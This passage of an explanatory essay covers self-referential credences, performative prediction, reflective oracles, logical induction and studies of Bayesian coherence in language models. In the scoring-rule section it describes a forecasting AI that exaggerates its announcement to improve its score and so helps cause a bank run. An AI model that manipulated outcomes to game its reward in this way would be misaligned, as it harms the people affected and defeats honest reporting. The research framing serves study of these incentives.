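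Lin and colleagues' remedy resembles counterfactual teaching. The model writes a final answer after the piecemeal conversation, and a frozen copy that was given the whole problem at once assigns a probability to each possible next word at every point of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. This raised accuracy in piecemeal conversations from 65.9% to 82.5%, compared with 74.8% for reinforcement learning and no gain from training on fixed answers. With the wrong solution planted as its own work, the trained model still solved 89.3% of problems. Unlike Ortega's expert, though, the copy has no information that the model hasn't also received by the end of the conversation.

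A simpler repair is to delete the model's earlier replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that this recovers much of the lost accuracy. But deletion removes more than an intervention would, because the intervention formula drops $P(a \mid \theta)$ and keeps $P(o \mid \theta, a)$, the probability of what happened next given the action. If a user answers a reply with "no, the other one", the model needs to see the reply to understand the correction. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates that models rely too heavily on their earlier replies in about 14% of turns, based on 150 real conversations that another model classified.

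A model can treat its own words differently from a user's only if it can tell them apart. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models can, even when their own text isn't marked as theirs. Each of five models was more certain about the next word when reading its own responses than when reading similar responses by the other four. A version of Llama that had only learned to predict text showed almost no such difference. In OLMo 3, the difference first appeared when developers trained it on example conversations, before any reinforcement learning. So chat models have some of the information they would need to avoid self-delusion. But self-delusion would also make a model more certain after reading its own words, so this result doesn't show that chat models use the information correctly.

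## Credences that affect their own truth

In the prize-or-frog problem, the model's false certainty does not affect where the prize is, so there is a fact for its credence to match. The truth of some other propositions depends on the credence itself. A bank may fail because people expect it to, and an agent can also form beliefs about its own beliefs.

### A proposition with no stable credence

Let L be the proposition that the agent's credence in L is below 1/2. If the credence is 0.4, L is true, and an agent that knows its own credence can work this out and should move to 1. But a credence of 1 makes L false, so the agent should move to 0, which makes L true again. A credence of 1/2 also makes L false. Campbell-Moore (2016) studies a nearly identical sentence in *Self-Referential Probability*. Philosophers call such cases the Probabilistic Liar, after the liar sentence "this sentence is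 false".

A coherent agent gives the same credence to two propositions that it knows to be equivalent, so

$$c(L) = c\big(\text{"}c(L) < 1/2\text{"}\big)$$

If the agent is also certain of its own credences, the right-hand side is 1 when $c(L)$ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No value of $c(L)$ satisfies the equation, so a coherent agent that understands L can't know exactly what its credence in L is.

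A bookmaker who knows the agent's credence in L can also win with a single bet, whatever the credence is. At a credence of 0.4, the agent will sell a ticket on L for 0.40, but L is then true, so the agent must pay out 1. At 0.6, L is false, and the agent will pay 0.60 for a worthless ticket. Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent in this situation should not bet according to its credences.

### Caie's argument for incoherence

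Michael Caie argued in 2013 that incoherent credences can be rational in such cases, because they are the most accurate available. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the sum of squared distances from the truth, and judge each pair of credences by the truth values that result from having it.

| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | L is | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.5202 |
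| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 2 |

The most accurate pair of credences is 0.5 in L and 1 in not-L, even though this pair is incoherent. A credence in L is always at least 0.5 away from the truth. When that credence is exactly 0.5, L is false, so a credence of 1 in not-L is perfectly accurate.

This is compatible with the theorem that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth whatever the truth is. Carr points out in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that the theorem compares different credences in the same state of the world, including states in which the agent doesn't have those credences. Caie instead compares credences as decision theory compares actions, by what would be true if the agent adopted them. Coherent credences of 0.25 in L and 0.75 in its negation would lower the inaccuracy from 0.25 to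 0.125 if L stayed false. But an agent with credence 0.25 in L makes L true, which raises its inaccuracy to 1.125.

James Joyce replied that we should evaluate adopting a credence separately from having it. He drew an analogy with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the predictor has already acted. But before the prediction, they would take a pill that made them leave the second box, while still considering that later choice irrational. Similarly, we could advise someone to adopt credences of 0.5 and 1 and still criticize the resulting state of mind.

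Catrin Campbell-Moore argues in a 2015 reply, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, that Caie's criterion conflicts with Dutch book considerations and depends on the choice of scoring rule. The criterion allows a Dutch book because prices of 0.5 for L and 1 for not-L add up to more than 1. To see how the scoring rule matters, suppose the penalty for a credence $x$ is $2(1-x)^3$ if the proposition is true and $3x^2 - 2x^3$ if it is false. For ordinary propositions, this rule also makes coherent agents expect their own credences to do best. At $x = 1/2$ the penalty is 0.25 for a truth and 0.5 for a falsehood, so a credence in L just below 1/2, which makes L true, now does better than 1/2 itself. The best credence in not-L is then 0 instead of 1.

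Campbell-Moore also denies that the probability rules cause the failure of self-knowledge. The contradiction above partly supports this, because its derivation never used the addition rule. Even without that rule, an agent that gives equivalent propositions equal credence could still be unable to know its own credence in L. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that the rational response is to suspend judgement. Suspending judgement avoids choosing a number, but an agent that must act on L still needs some way to weigh the possibilities.

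### Beliefs that make themselves true

Carr finds cases like L inconclusive because every option looks bad, and prefers a case in which beliefs come true. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do one. Before you heard this, your credence in success conditional on the teacher's claim was 0.5. Conditioning on the claim therefore gives you credence 0.5, so your chance of success is also 0.5.

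Accuracy gives a different answer. With credence $n$, your expected squared error is

$$n(1-n)^2 + (1-n)n^2 = n(1-n)$$

This is 0.25 at $n = 0.5$ and 0 at both ends. Becoming certain of either success or failure therefore maximizes your accuracy.

Hilary Greaves accepts that only 0 and 1 are rational in such a case. Carr disagrees, because the teacher's information favours neither success nor failure. It would be odd for evidence to support certainty in either direction and nothing in between. You might also have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such cases. Joyce's distinction doesn't help here, because if you are certain that you will do a handstand and you do it, the only thing open to criticism is how you became certain.

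Carr therefore keeps the probability rules and conditioning, and gives up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. But then the accuracy arguments for these rules no longer have an obvious justification, because it is unclear why it should matter that other credences would be closer to the truth in a world where you don't have them. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also conclude that a norm many of these arguments depend on can't hold if we evaluate credences as we evaluate actions.

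In Greaves's best-known case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability $1 - x/2$, where $x$ is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If her credence is 1, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected squared error is at least $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. If her credence is 0, her squared error about the child in front of her is 1, but all ten others will come out and she can be certain that they will, so her total error is only 1. Emily therefore minimizes her total inaccuracy by being certain that there is no child in front of her, even though she plainly sees one.

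### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public forecast can have similar effects. Suppose a petrol shortage becomes likelier the more people expect one, so that its probability is $0.3 + 0.5p$ when a forecaster announces $p$. Announcing 0.2 makes the probability 0.4, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.75. The only announcement that remains accurate after people have heard it is the solution of

$$p = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

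which is 0.6. This is a fixed point of the response. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 and keeps correcting the announcement will go to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. The corrections shrink because the response has a slope of 0.5. Whenever the slope stays below some number less than 1 in size, there is exactly one fixed point and this procedure finds it.

A steeper response can have several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The probability of a run after the announcement $p$ is

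$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The bracketed product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. Repeated correction moves a forecast of 0.5 down to 0.1 and a forecast of 0.7 up to 0.9. A forecaster could announce either 0.1 or 0.9 and be perfectly accurate, but announcing 0.9 makes a run much more likely.

There may also be no fixed point. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the announced probability of a traffic jam is at least 1/2, and crowd onto it otherwise. If a jam has probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, no announcement is accurate. This can happen only if the response $f$ is discontinuous. The difference $f(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$, so if $f$ is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere. The proposition L has the same structure as the traffic example, with probabilities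 of 1 and 0 in place of 0.9 and 0.1.

### What scoring rules reward

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error or the logarithmic penalty, is an accuracy measure that passes Predd and colleagues' test. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their actual credence. The usual proofs assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

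Without it, honesty may not pay. If a forecaster announces $p$ and the event then has probability $q$, the expected squared error is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The first term measures how far the announcement is from the true probability $q$, and the second measures how hard the event is to predict even for someone who knows $q$. For the petrol shortage, $q = 0.3 + 0.5p$, and the total simplifies to $0.3 - 0.1p$. The honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24. The forecaster can reduce this to 0.20, the minimum, by announcing that a shortage is certain, even though its probability is then only 0.8.

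The logarithmic rule discourages this extreme because it imposes an infinite penalty if an event announced as certain fails to occur. But it still rewards exaggeration. The best announcement is about 0.82, which makes the actual probability about 0.71. (A language model learning from existing text has no such incentive, because its predictions can't change what people have already written.)

Near a fixed point, a small exaggeration raises the first term very little, because that term grows only with the square of the misreport. But the exaggeration also changes $q$ in direct proportion to its size, and the forecaster gains if that makes the event more predictable. Under squared error, honesty can be optimal at a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 only if the fixed point is 1/2 or small changes in the report do not affect $q$ there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for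 any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best report is almost never a fixed point of this kind when the response is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family.

In the bank example, the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain lowers the expected error to 0.054, because the announcement raises the probability of a run to 0.946. No announcement of a low probability does as well, so a forecaster who cared only about this score would help to bring down the bank.

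Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can encourage manipulation and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some proper rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided we know a limit on the forecaster's influence. However, these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might predict poorly where the reward is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee that the best report is arbitrarily close to a fixed point.

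They also consider changing what the forecaster optimizes. Suppose it takes as given the probability that its last announcement produced, chooses the best report for that probability, and repeats. This is the correction procedure from the petrol example, where it leads to the honest forecast of 0.6. In the bank example, it leads to 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the first announcement. The forecaster no longer chooses a fixed point to improve its score, but a bad first announcement can still lead to a bank run. In the traffic example, the forecaster would switch between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

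### Probabilities that almost know themselves

One technical fix gives up exact self-knowledge. Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem shows that a consistent language that can express enough arithmetic can't define its own truth, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is false". In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with a probability assignment P, in a language that can express statements about P. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

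They require P to be coherent and to know its own values in the following sense. For every sentence φ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(\text{"}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{"}\big) = 1$$

Let L now be the sentence "$P(L) < 1/2$". If $P(L)$ were 0.4, we could take $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, and P would have to assign probability 1 to the sentence "$P(L) < 0.5$". That sentence is L, so $P(L)$ would be 1, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every value below 1/2. If $P(L)$ were above 1/2, P would have to assign probability 1 to "$P(L) > 1/2$", so $P(L)$ would be 0, which is also a contradiction. The only remaining value is 1/2.

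There is no contradiction at exactly 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to P(L) lying between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and within any other positive margin of 1/2. But every such interval includes numbers on both sides of 1/2, so P can assign probability 1/2 to P(L) being slightly below 1/2. If the rule used $\le$ instead of $<$, we could set $a$ and $b$ both to 1/2, and the contradiction would return.

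To prove that such a P exists, we associate each coherent assignment P with the set of coherent assignments P′ that are certain of every true statement of the form "$a < P(\varphi) < b$". This set is never empty, because we can interpret the symbol P as the actual P and give every sentence 1 or 0 according to whether it is true on that interpretation. A weighted average of two assignments in the set is also in the set. And if a sequence of assignments P converges, and a P′ chosen from each one's set also converges, then the limit of the P′ is in the set for the limit of the P. This holds because when the limiting value of $P(\varphi)$ is strictly between a and b, values close enough to it are too. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set and so has the required self-knowledge, though the proof doesn't provide a way to compute it.

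### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers programs' questions. A program can ask whether a program M, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If M always halts, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above $p$ and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

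A program can ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle instead says yes with probability $r$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. Only $r = 1/2$ works, because the probability of outputting 1 then equals the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random.

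The general existence proof applies the same reasoning to all questions at once:

1. Assign every possible question a probability of receiving the answer yes.
2. Given these probabilities, work out how often each program outputs 1.
3. For each question, find the permitted probabilities of yes. They are only 1 above the threshold, only 0 below it, and everything from 0 to 1 exactly at it.
4. Use a fixed-point theorem to find an assignment in which every probability is among the permitted ones.

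The last step works because permitting every probability at the threshold fills in the jump from 0 to 1. A program that halts can query the oracle only finitely many times, so its output also depends continuously on the oracle's answers. The definition constrains the oracle somewhat less for programs that might run forever.

Fallenstein and colleagues use such oracles to describe agents that reason about environments containing other agents like themselves. The oracles also allow universal agents, which are Bayesian agents that include themselves among their hypotheses. However, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says it is hard to justify assuming that all the agents share one oracle.

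Randomizing helps less in the traffic example. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.4 and 0.6, then before the toss the probability of a jam is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. But once drivers hear the announcement, the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and the announcement is wrong either way. An agent that learned the result of its own random choice about L would have the same problem.

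### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that is computable but far too slow to use. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, as if they were prices in a market. The traders are efficient programs that buy and sell according to the prices. By definition, no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. The traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a fixed-point argument again shows that suitable prices exist each day, and the algorithm can find good enough approximations to them.

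The inductor's self-knowledge improves with time. Let $P_n$ be its probabilities on day $n$. Take an efficiently computable list of sentences $\varphi_n$, one for each day, and suitable limits $a_n$ and $b_n$. For any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero, there are error bounds $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that

$$\text{if } a_n + \delta_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n - \delta_n, \text{ then } P_n\big(\text{"}a_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{"}\big) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$$

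If the probability lies outside the interval by at least the margin, the inductor assigns less than $\varepsilon_n$ to the claim that the probability is inside. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the inductor assigns probability 0.43 to some sentence. Late enough in the process, it will be nearly certain that this probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. If the probability were 0.495, the theorem would guarantee nothing about this interval.

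Let $L_n$ be the statement that the inductor's probability for $L_n$ on day $n$ is below 1/2. If this probability were 0.45 on infinitely many days, $L_n$ would be true on all of them. A trader who bought more the further the price fell below 0.49 would gain 0.55 per ticket on those days and make unlimited profits. A trader who sold above 0.51 would similarly profit if prices stayed too high. The probabilities must therefore approach 1/2, where the inductor can't estimate them precisely enough to determine whether $L_n$ is true.

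*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors also trust their future probabilities, but with limited precision. Van Fraassen's exact reflection principle would be too strong. Suppose, for example, that a sentence says my credence in it tomorrow will be below 1/2. Given that tomorrow's credence will be 0.4, the sentence is true, so my credence in it now, conditional on that fact, should be 1, but reflection requires 0.4.

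These guarantees concern what happens eventually and set no limit on how long the inductor takes to estimate its own probabilities accurately. They don't apply to a trained network unless someone can show that it meets the market requirement.

### Garrabrant's restriction

Garrabrant has also argued that the usual reasons for Bayesian probability apply only to matters the agent doesn't influence. The accuracy argument, for example, requires holding the facts fixed while comparing credences. He suggests splitting a fact the agent partly controls into a part the agent controls and a part it doesn't, though he isn't sure this is always possible.

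In the petrol shortage example, we can separate what the forecaster must predict from what it must decide. Suppose a random number $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is a shortage if $u$ is less than $0.3 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is the announced probability. The forecaster doesn't influence $u$ and can have ordinary credences about it. If $u$ is below 0.3, there will be a shortage whatever the forecaster announces, and if it is above 0.8, there won't be one. In between, the outcome depends on the announcement, so the forecaster has to choose $p$ as one chooses an action. If the aim is to prevent a shortage, the best choice is 0, although the probability of a shortage is then 0.3. If the aim is to tell readers the truth, the best choice is 0.6, because the probability of a shortage is then also 0.6. Separating prediction from decision doesn't determine which aim to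 adopt.

L leaves the agent nothing to predict, which fits Garrabrant's view. The handstand fits it too, because the probability rules allow any credence from 0 to 1, and whichever one the agent holds becomes the correct chance. But the restriction is too strong if it means that probabilities can't be coherent on matters the agent controls. The forecast of 0.6 is coherent and accurate, and Christiano's group found a coherent assignment that gives L probability 1/2. The restriction is more convincing as a claim about justification, since an argument that holds the facts fixed can't show that credences which change those facts should be coherent. Garrabrant thinks this may be why logical inductors don't seem entirely Bayesian.

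Emily's case is harder for him. Her credence doesn't affect whether there is a child in front of her, so by his standard she should form it in the ordinary Bayesian way and believe the child is there. But it does affect the ten children in the summerhouse. Someone who wants to minimize total error can accept that Emily's credence has no effect on the child she sees and still ask why its effect on the other ten shouldn't count.

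## Tests of coherence in language models

Researchers have mostly tested language models on coin tosses, exam questions and forecasts. A model's credences don't affect the answers to these, so the usual arguments for coherence apply. Researchers have rarely asked models about propositions like L, whose truth depends on the model's own credence.

### Prediction as implicit inference

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the prompt lists a series of coin tosses, the model's prediction for the next toss reflects how often the coin has landed heads. Many researchers have suggested that this in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the model conditions on the examples to infer a hidden fact that explains them, such as the coin's bias, and predicts accordingly.

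An urn shows how inference can be implicit. It starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". We draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another ball with the same mark. After $h$ heads in $n$ draws, the probability that the next ball says "heads" is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

The urn's probability of heads is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 1/3 after one tail. A Bayesian who starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely makes the same predictions about its tosses, although nothing in the urn represents a bias or a prior.

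The probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of the draws. Two heads and then a tail have probability $1/2 \times 2/3 \times 1/4 = 1/12$, and a tail and then two heads have probability $1/2 \times 1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/12$. This property is called exchangeability, and de Finetti proved that any predictor of infinite sequences that has it predicts like a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden parameter.

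Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a consequence of exchangeability to test language models. If order makes no difference, then given the first $n$ observations, the next one and one several places later must have the same distribution:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

To find the right-hand side, the tester lets the model generate the observations in between, records its next prediction, and averages these predictions over many runs. The equation is therefore a form of the martingale property, which requires the average future credence to equal the present one. It holds for any prior, so the tester doesn't need to know the model's. Failing the test rules out that a model is an exact Bayesian of this kind, but passing doesn't prove that it is one, because exchangeability requires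 more than this equation.

### Coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues illustrate why coherence matters with a trial of a headache drug. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the rest. The order of the patients doesn't matter. If the model's average prediction for patient 100 differs from its prediction for patient 51, it has changed its estimate of the drug's effect without data from any new patient. They call this an introspective hallucination.

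The experiments used three artificial tasks. The first was a sequence of zeros and ones, where the probability of a one was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was a sequence of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1, 0 or 1. In the third, short texts recorded whether patients had a symptom and a disease, and the probability of the disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model read some data and continued the sequence many times.

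In one check, the researchers compared the average of the first generated value with the averages of later ones. In another, they looked for changes that could be predicted from the model's previous output. Chance alone produces small differences, so they compared the results with those of a Bayesian model that started from a uniform prior. With this much data, a different prior would hardly have changed the comparison.

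The models mostly passed when they were given 50 zeros and ones and generated 25 more, and GPT-4 was the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100 more. On the bell curve with mean −1, every model in the comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

Models may fail over long continuations simply because they have more chances to lose track. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each step will do so in 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues expected this, so they limited the length of the runs and removed outliers. They also measured how fast the models' uncertainty about the probability of a one shrank as the data grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

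### What dependence on order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these failures but argue that they matter only as far as they worsen predictions. Suppose a Bayesian would give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads, and a model gives 0.6 when the examples come in one order and 0.4 when they come in another. The average of the model's two predictions matches the Bayesian's, but using only one of them raises the expected log loss by about 0.03 bits per toss above the Bayesian's 1 bit. In general, the model's expected excess loss for a single ordering is the excess loss of its averaged prediction plus the amount by which averaging would have reduced the loss.

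After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the extra penalty was 0.020 bits for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. With four outcomes it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (These figures blend the models' predictions with 1% of a uniform distribution, so that no outcome gets probability 0.)

Agreement with a Bayesian after 256 observations is weak evidence, because a forecaster that just repeats the observed frequencies would by then make nearly the same predictions. Chlon and colleagues therefore also looked at short sequences, where such a forecaster gives probability 0 to any outcome it hasn't seen. With four possible outcomes and four observations, the smaller model's predictions, averaged over orderings, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to that forecaster's.

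They attribute the dependence on order to positional encoding, the signal that marks each item's position in the input. Small networks they trained without this signal gave the same prediction for every ordering, apart from rounding errors.

This is a good defence of the models as forecasters, but an opponent can still exploit them. Someone who controls the order of the examples can buy a ticket on heads from the model above at 0.40 and sell it back at 0.60. The guaranteed profit of 0.20 per ticket is large even though the loss in predictive accuracy is small.

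### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, SongEun Kim and colleagues tested coherence with multiple-choice questions instead of artificial sequences. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuous output, so that it could see its earlier answers. Each answer was a single letter, so they could read the probability of every option directly from the model. They averaged these probabilities over many runs. On a common-sense question, the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

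The drift violates the martingale property. To reduce the drift, Kim and colleagues asked the question several times in the ordinary way and put these independent answers into the prompt as "seed answers". They also fine-tuned the model with a self-consistency loss. They estimated the model's average probabilities at two positions among the next six answers, then trained the earlier average towards the later one, which they held fixed. Both methods reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and combining them reduced it most.

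The effects on Llama's answers were less uniform. In this table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Method | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | Accuracy, AI2-ARC | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 0.127 |
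| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 62.3% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 0.067 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it reaches only after its first few answers. The accuracy figures make this doubtful, because in long runs without seeds the model got only half the CommonsenseQA questions right, compared with 78% when it answered once. The probabilities may have settled on something worse than the model's first response. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that less drift didn't always mean better calibration.

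They also point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Suppose a model gives option A a credence of 0.5, moves to 0.8 if it then answers A and to 0.2 if it answers B, and always returns to 0.5 after the following answer. The average is 0.5 at every step. But whenever the model's credence is 0.8, it will fall to 0.5 after the next answer, so its average future credence doesn't equal its present one. To detect such cases, the researchers also measured drift from particular histories of up to eight answers. Fine-tuning reduced this drift too.

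### An urn that learns nothing

A model could have the martingale property exactly and still treat its own outputs wrongly. Suppose a model starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and writes down imaginary tosses sampled from its own predictions. It should treat these tosses as interventions, which leave its credence unchanged. If it instead conditions on them as though they were real, its credence shifts with each toss, as in a Pólya urn, but still satisfies the martingale property.

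| Credence that the coin will land heads | After writing "heads" | After writing "tails" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its output as a toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Treats its output as an intervention | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both versions pass the test, although nobody has tossed the coin and there is nothing to learn. The first version's error also grows as it imagines more tosses. After 98 imaginary tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 98 is equally likely, so in about a fifth of runs the first version ends with a credence of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, which stays at 1/2. Passing a martingale test therefore doesn't show that a model treats its own outputs correctly.

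Imaginary tosses can be used to measure how uncertain the model is about the coin's bias. If we run the urn many times, the spread of its limiting values shows this uncertainty. Statisticians call the distribution of these values a martingale posterior. But a single run should not be taken as evidence about the coin.

The same problem affects the experiment with repeated answers. A model might answer C 60% of the time and then repeat its first answer forever. C would then make up 60% of the answers at every position across runs. The self-consistency loss compares only these averages across runs, so training would not change the model. Yet the model becomes certain after its first answer, which gave it no new information about the question. To detect this, we would have to measure how far individual runs move from their starting point.

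### Comparing updates with Bayes' theorem

A more direct approach is to measure the quantities in Bayes' theorem separately. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, did this for models that had only learned to predict text. For two competing hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, a coherent model satisfies

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

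The left-hand side is the model's actual update, and the right-hand side is the update implied by its own likelihoods. Imran and colleagues obtained each probability in a separate run, from the probability the model gave to the words expressing the hypothesis or the evidence. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 comparisons, so 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

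The coefficient was 0.477 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters, 0.739 for a Llama model with 8 billion and 0.743 for a Qwen2.5 model with nearly 15 billion. Across five families of models, it correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also correlated positively with scores on six standard benchmarks, though only four of these correlations were statistically significant. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because the study measured the size of errors, which can penalize models for more confident predictions.

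But a correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always updated half as much as it should would have a correlation of 1. All the models updated too little, and even the 15-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a slope of 0.482, where 1 would be correct. With this slope, the model in the earlier example that noticed an odd feature would raise its credence in being tested from 1% to about 4%, instead of 16.8%.

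The slope may exaggerate the incoherence. The probability a model gives to a sentence also depends on its wording, and random error in the measured likelihoods flattens the slope even if the underlying beliefs are coherent. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the evidence was less likely text. They tested only models with at most 15 billion parameters, none of which had been trained as an assistant.

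### Current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current assistants on the law of total probability, from which the martingale property follows. Here the law sums over the possible states of a hidden cause instead of the things an agent might learn. In one task, a news source of unknown reliability reports a claim, and the prompt includes the source's track record. Potash asked the model for the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is not, each in a separate conversation.

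Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.55 when asked directly. It also gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, 0.7 that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if not. These last three probabilities imply $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.62$ for the claim. Potash measures the gap between 0.55 and 0.62 as a difference in log odds, which is 0.29 here. He also repeats some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from a gap that persists across wordings.

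| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap. It was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The average gap was less than 2 percentage points for the two most coherent models. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording. Averaging answers across several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's inconsistency, while much of Gemini's would remain.

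When the synthetic problems stated every number, all the models were almost perfectly consistent. Gaps appeared mainly when a claim combined several linked statements, and were largest when the prompt also described the probabilities only in words. On those problems, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These results come from only 90 problems, so the ranking of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain.

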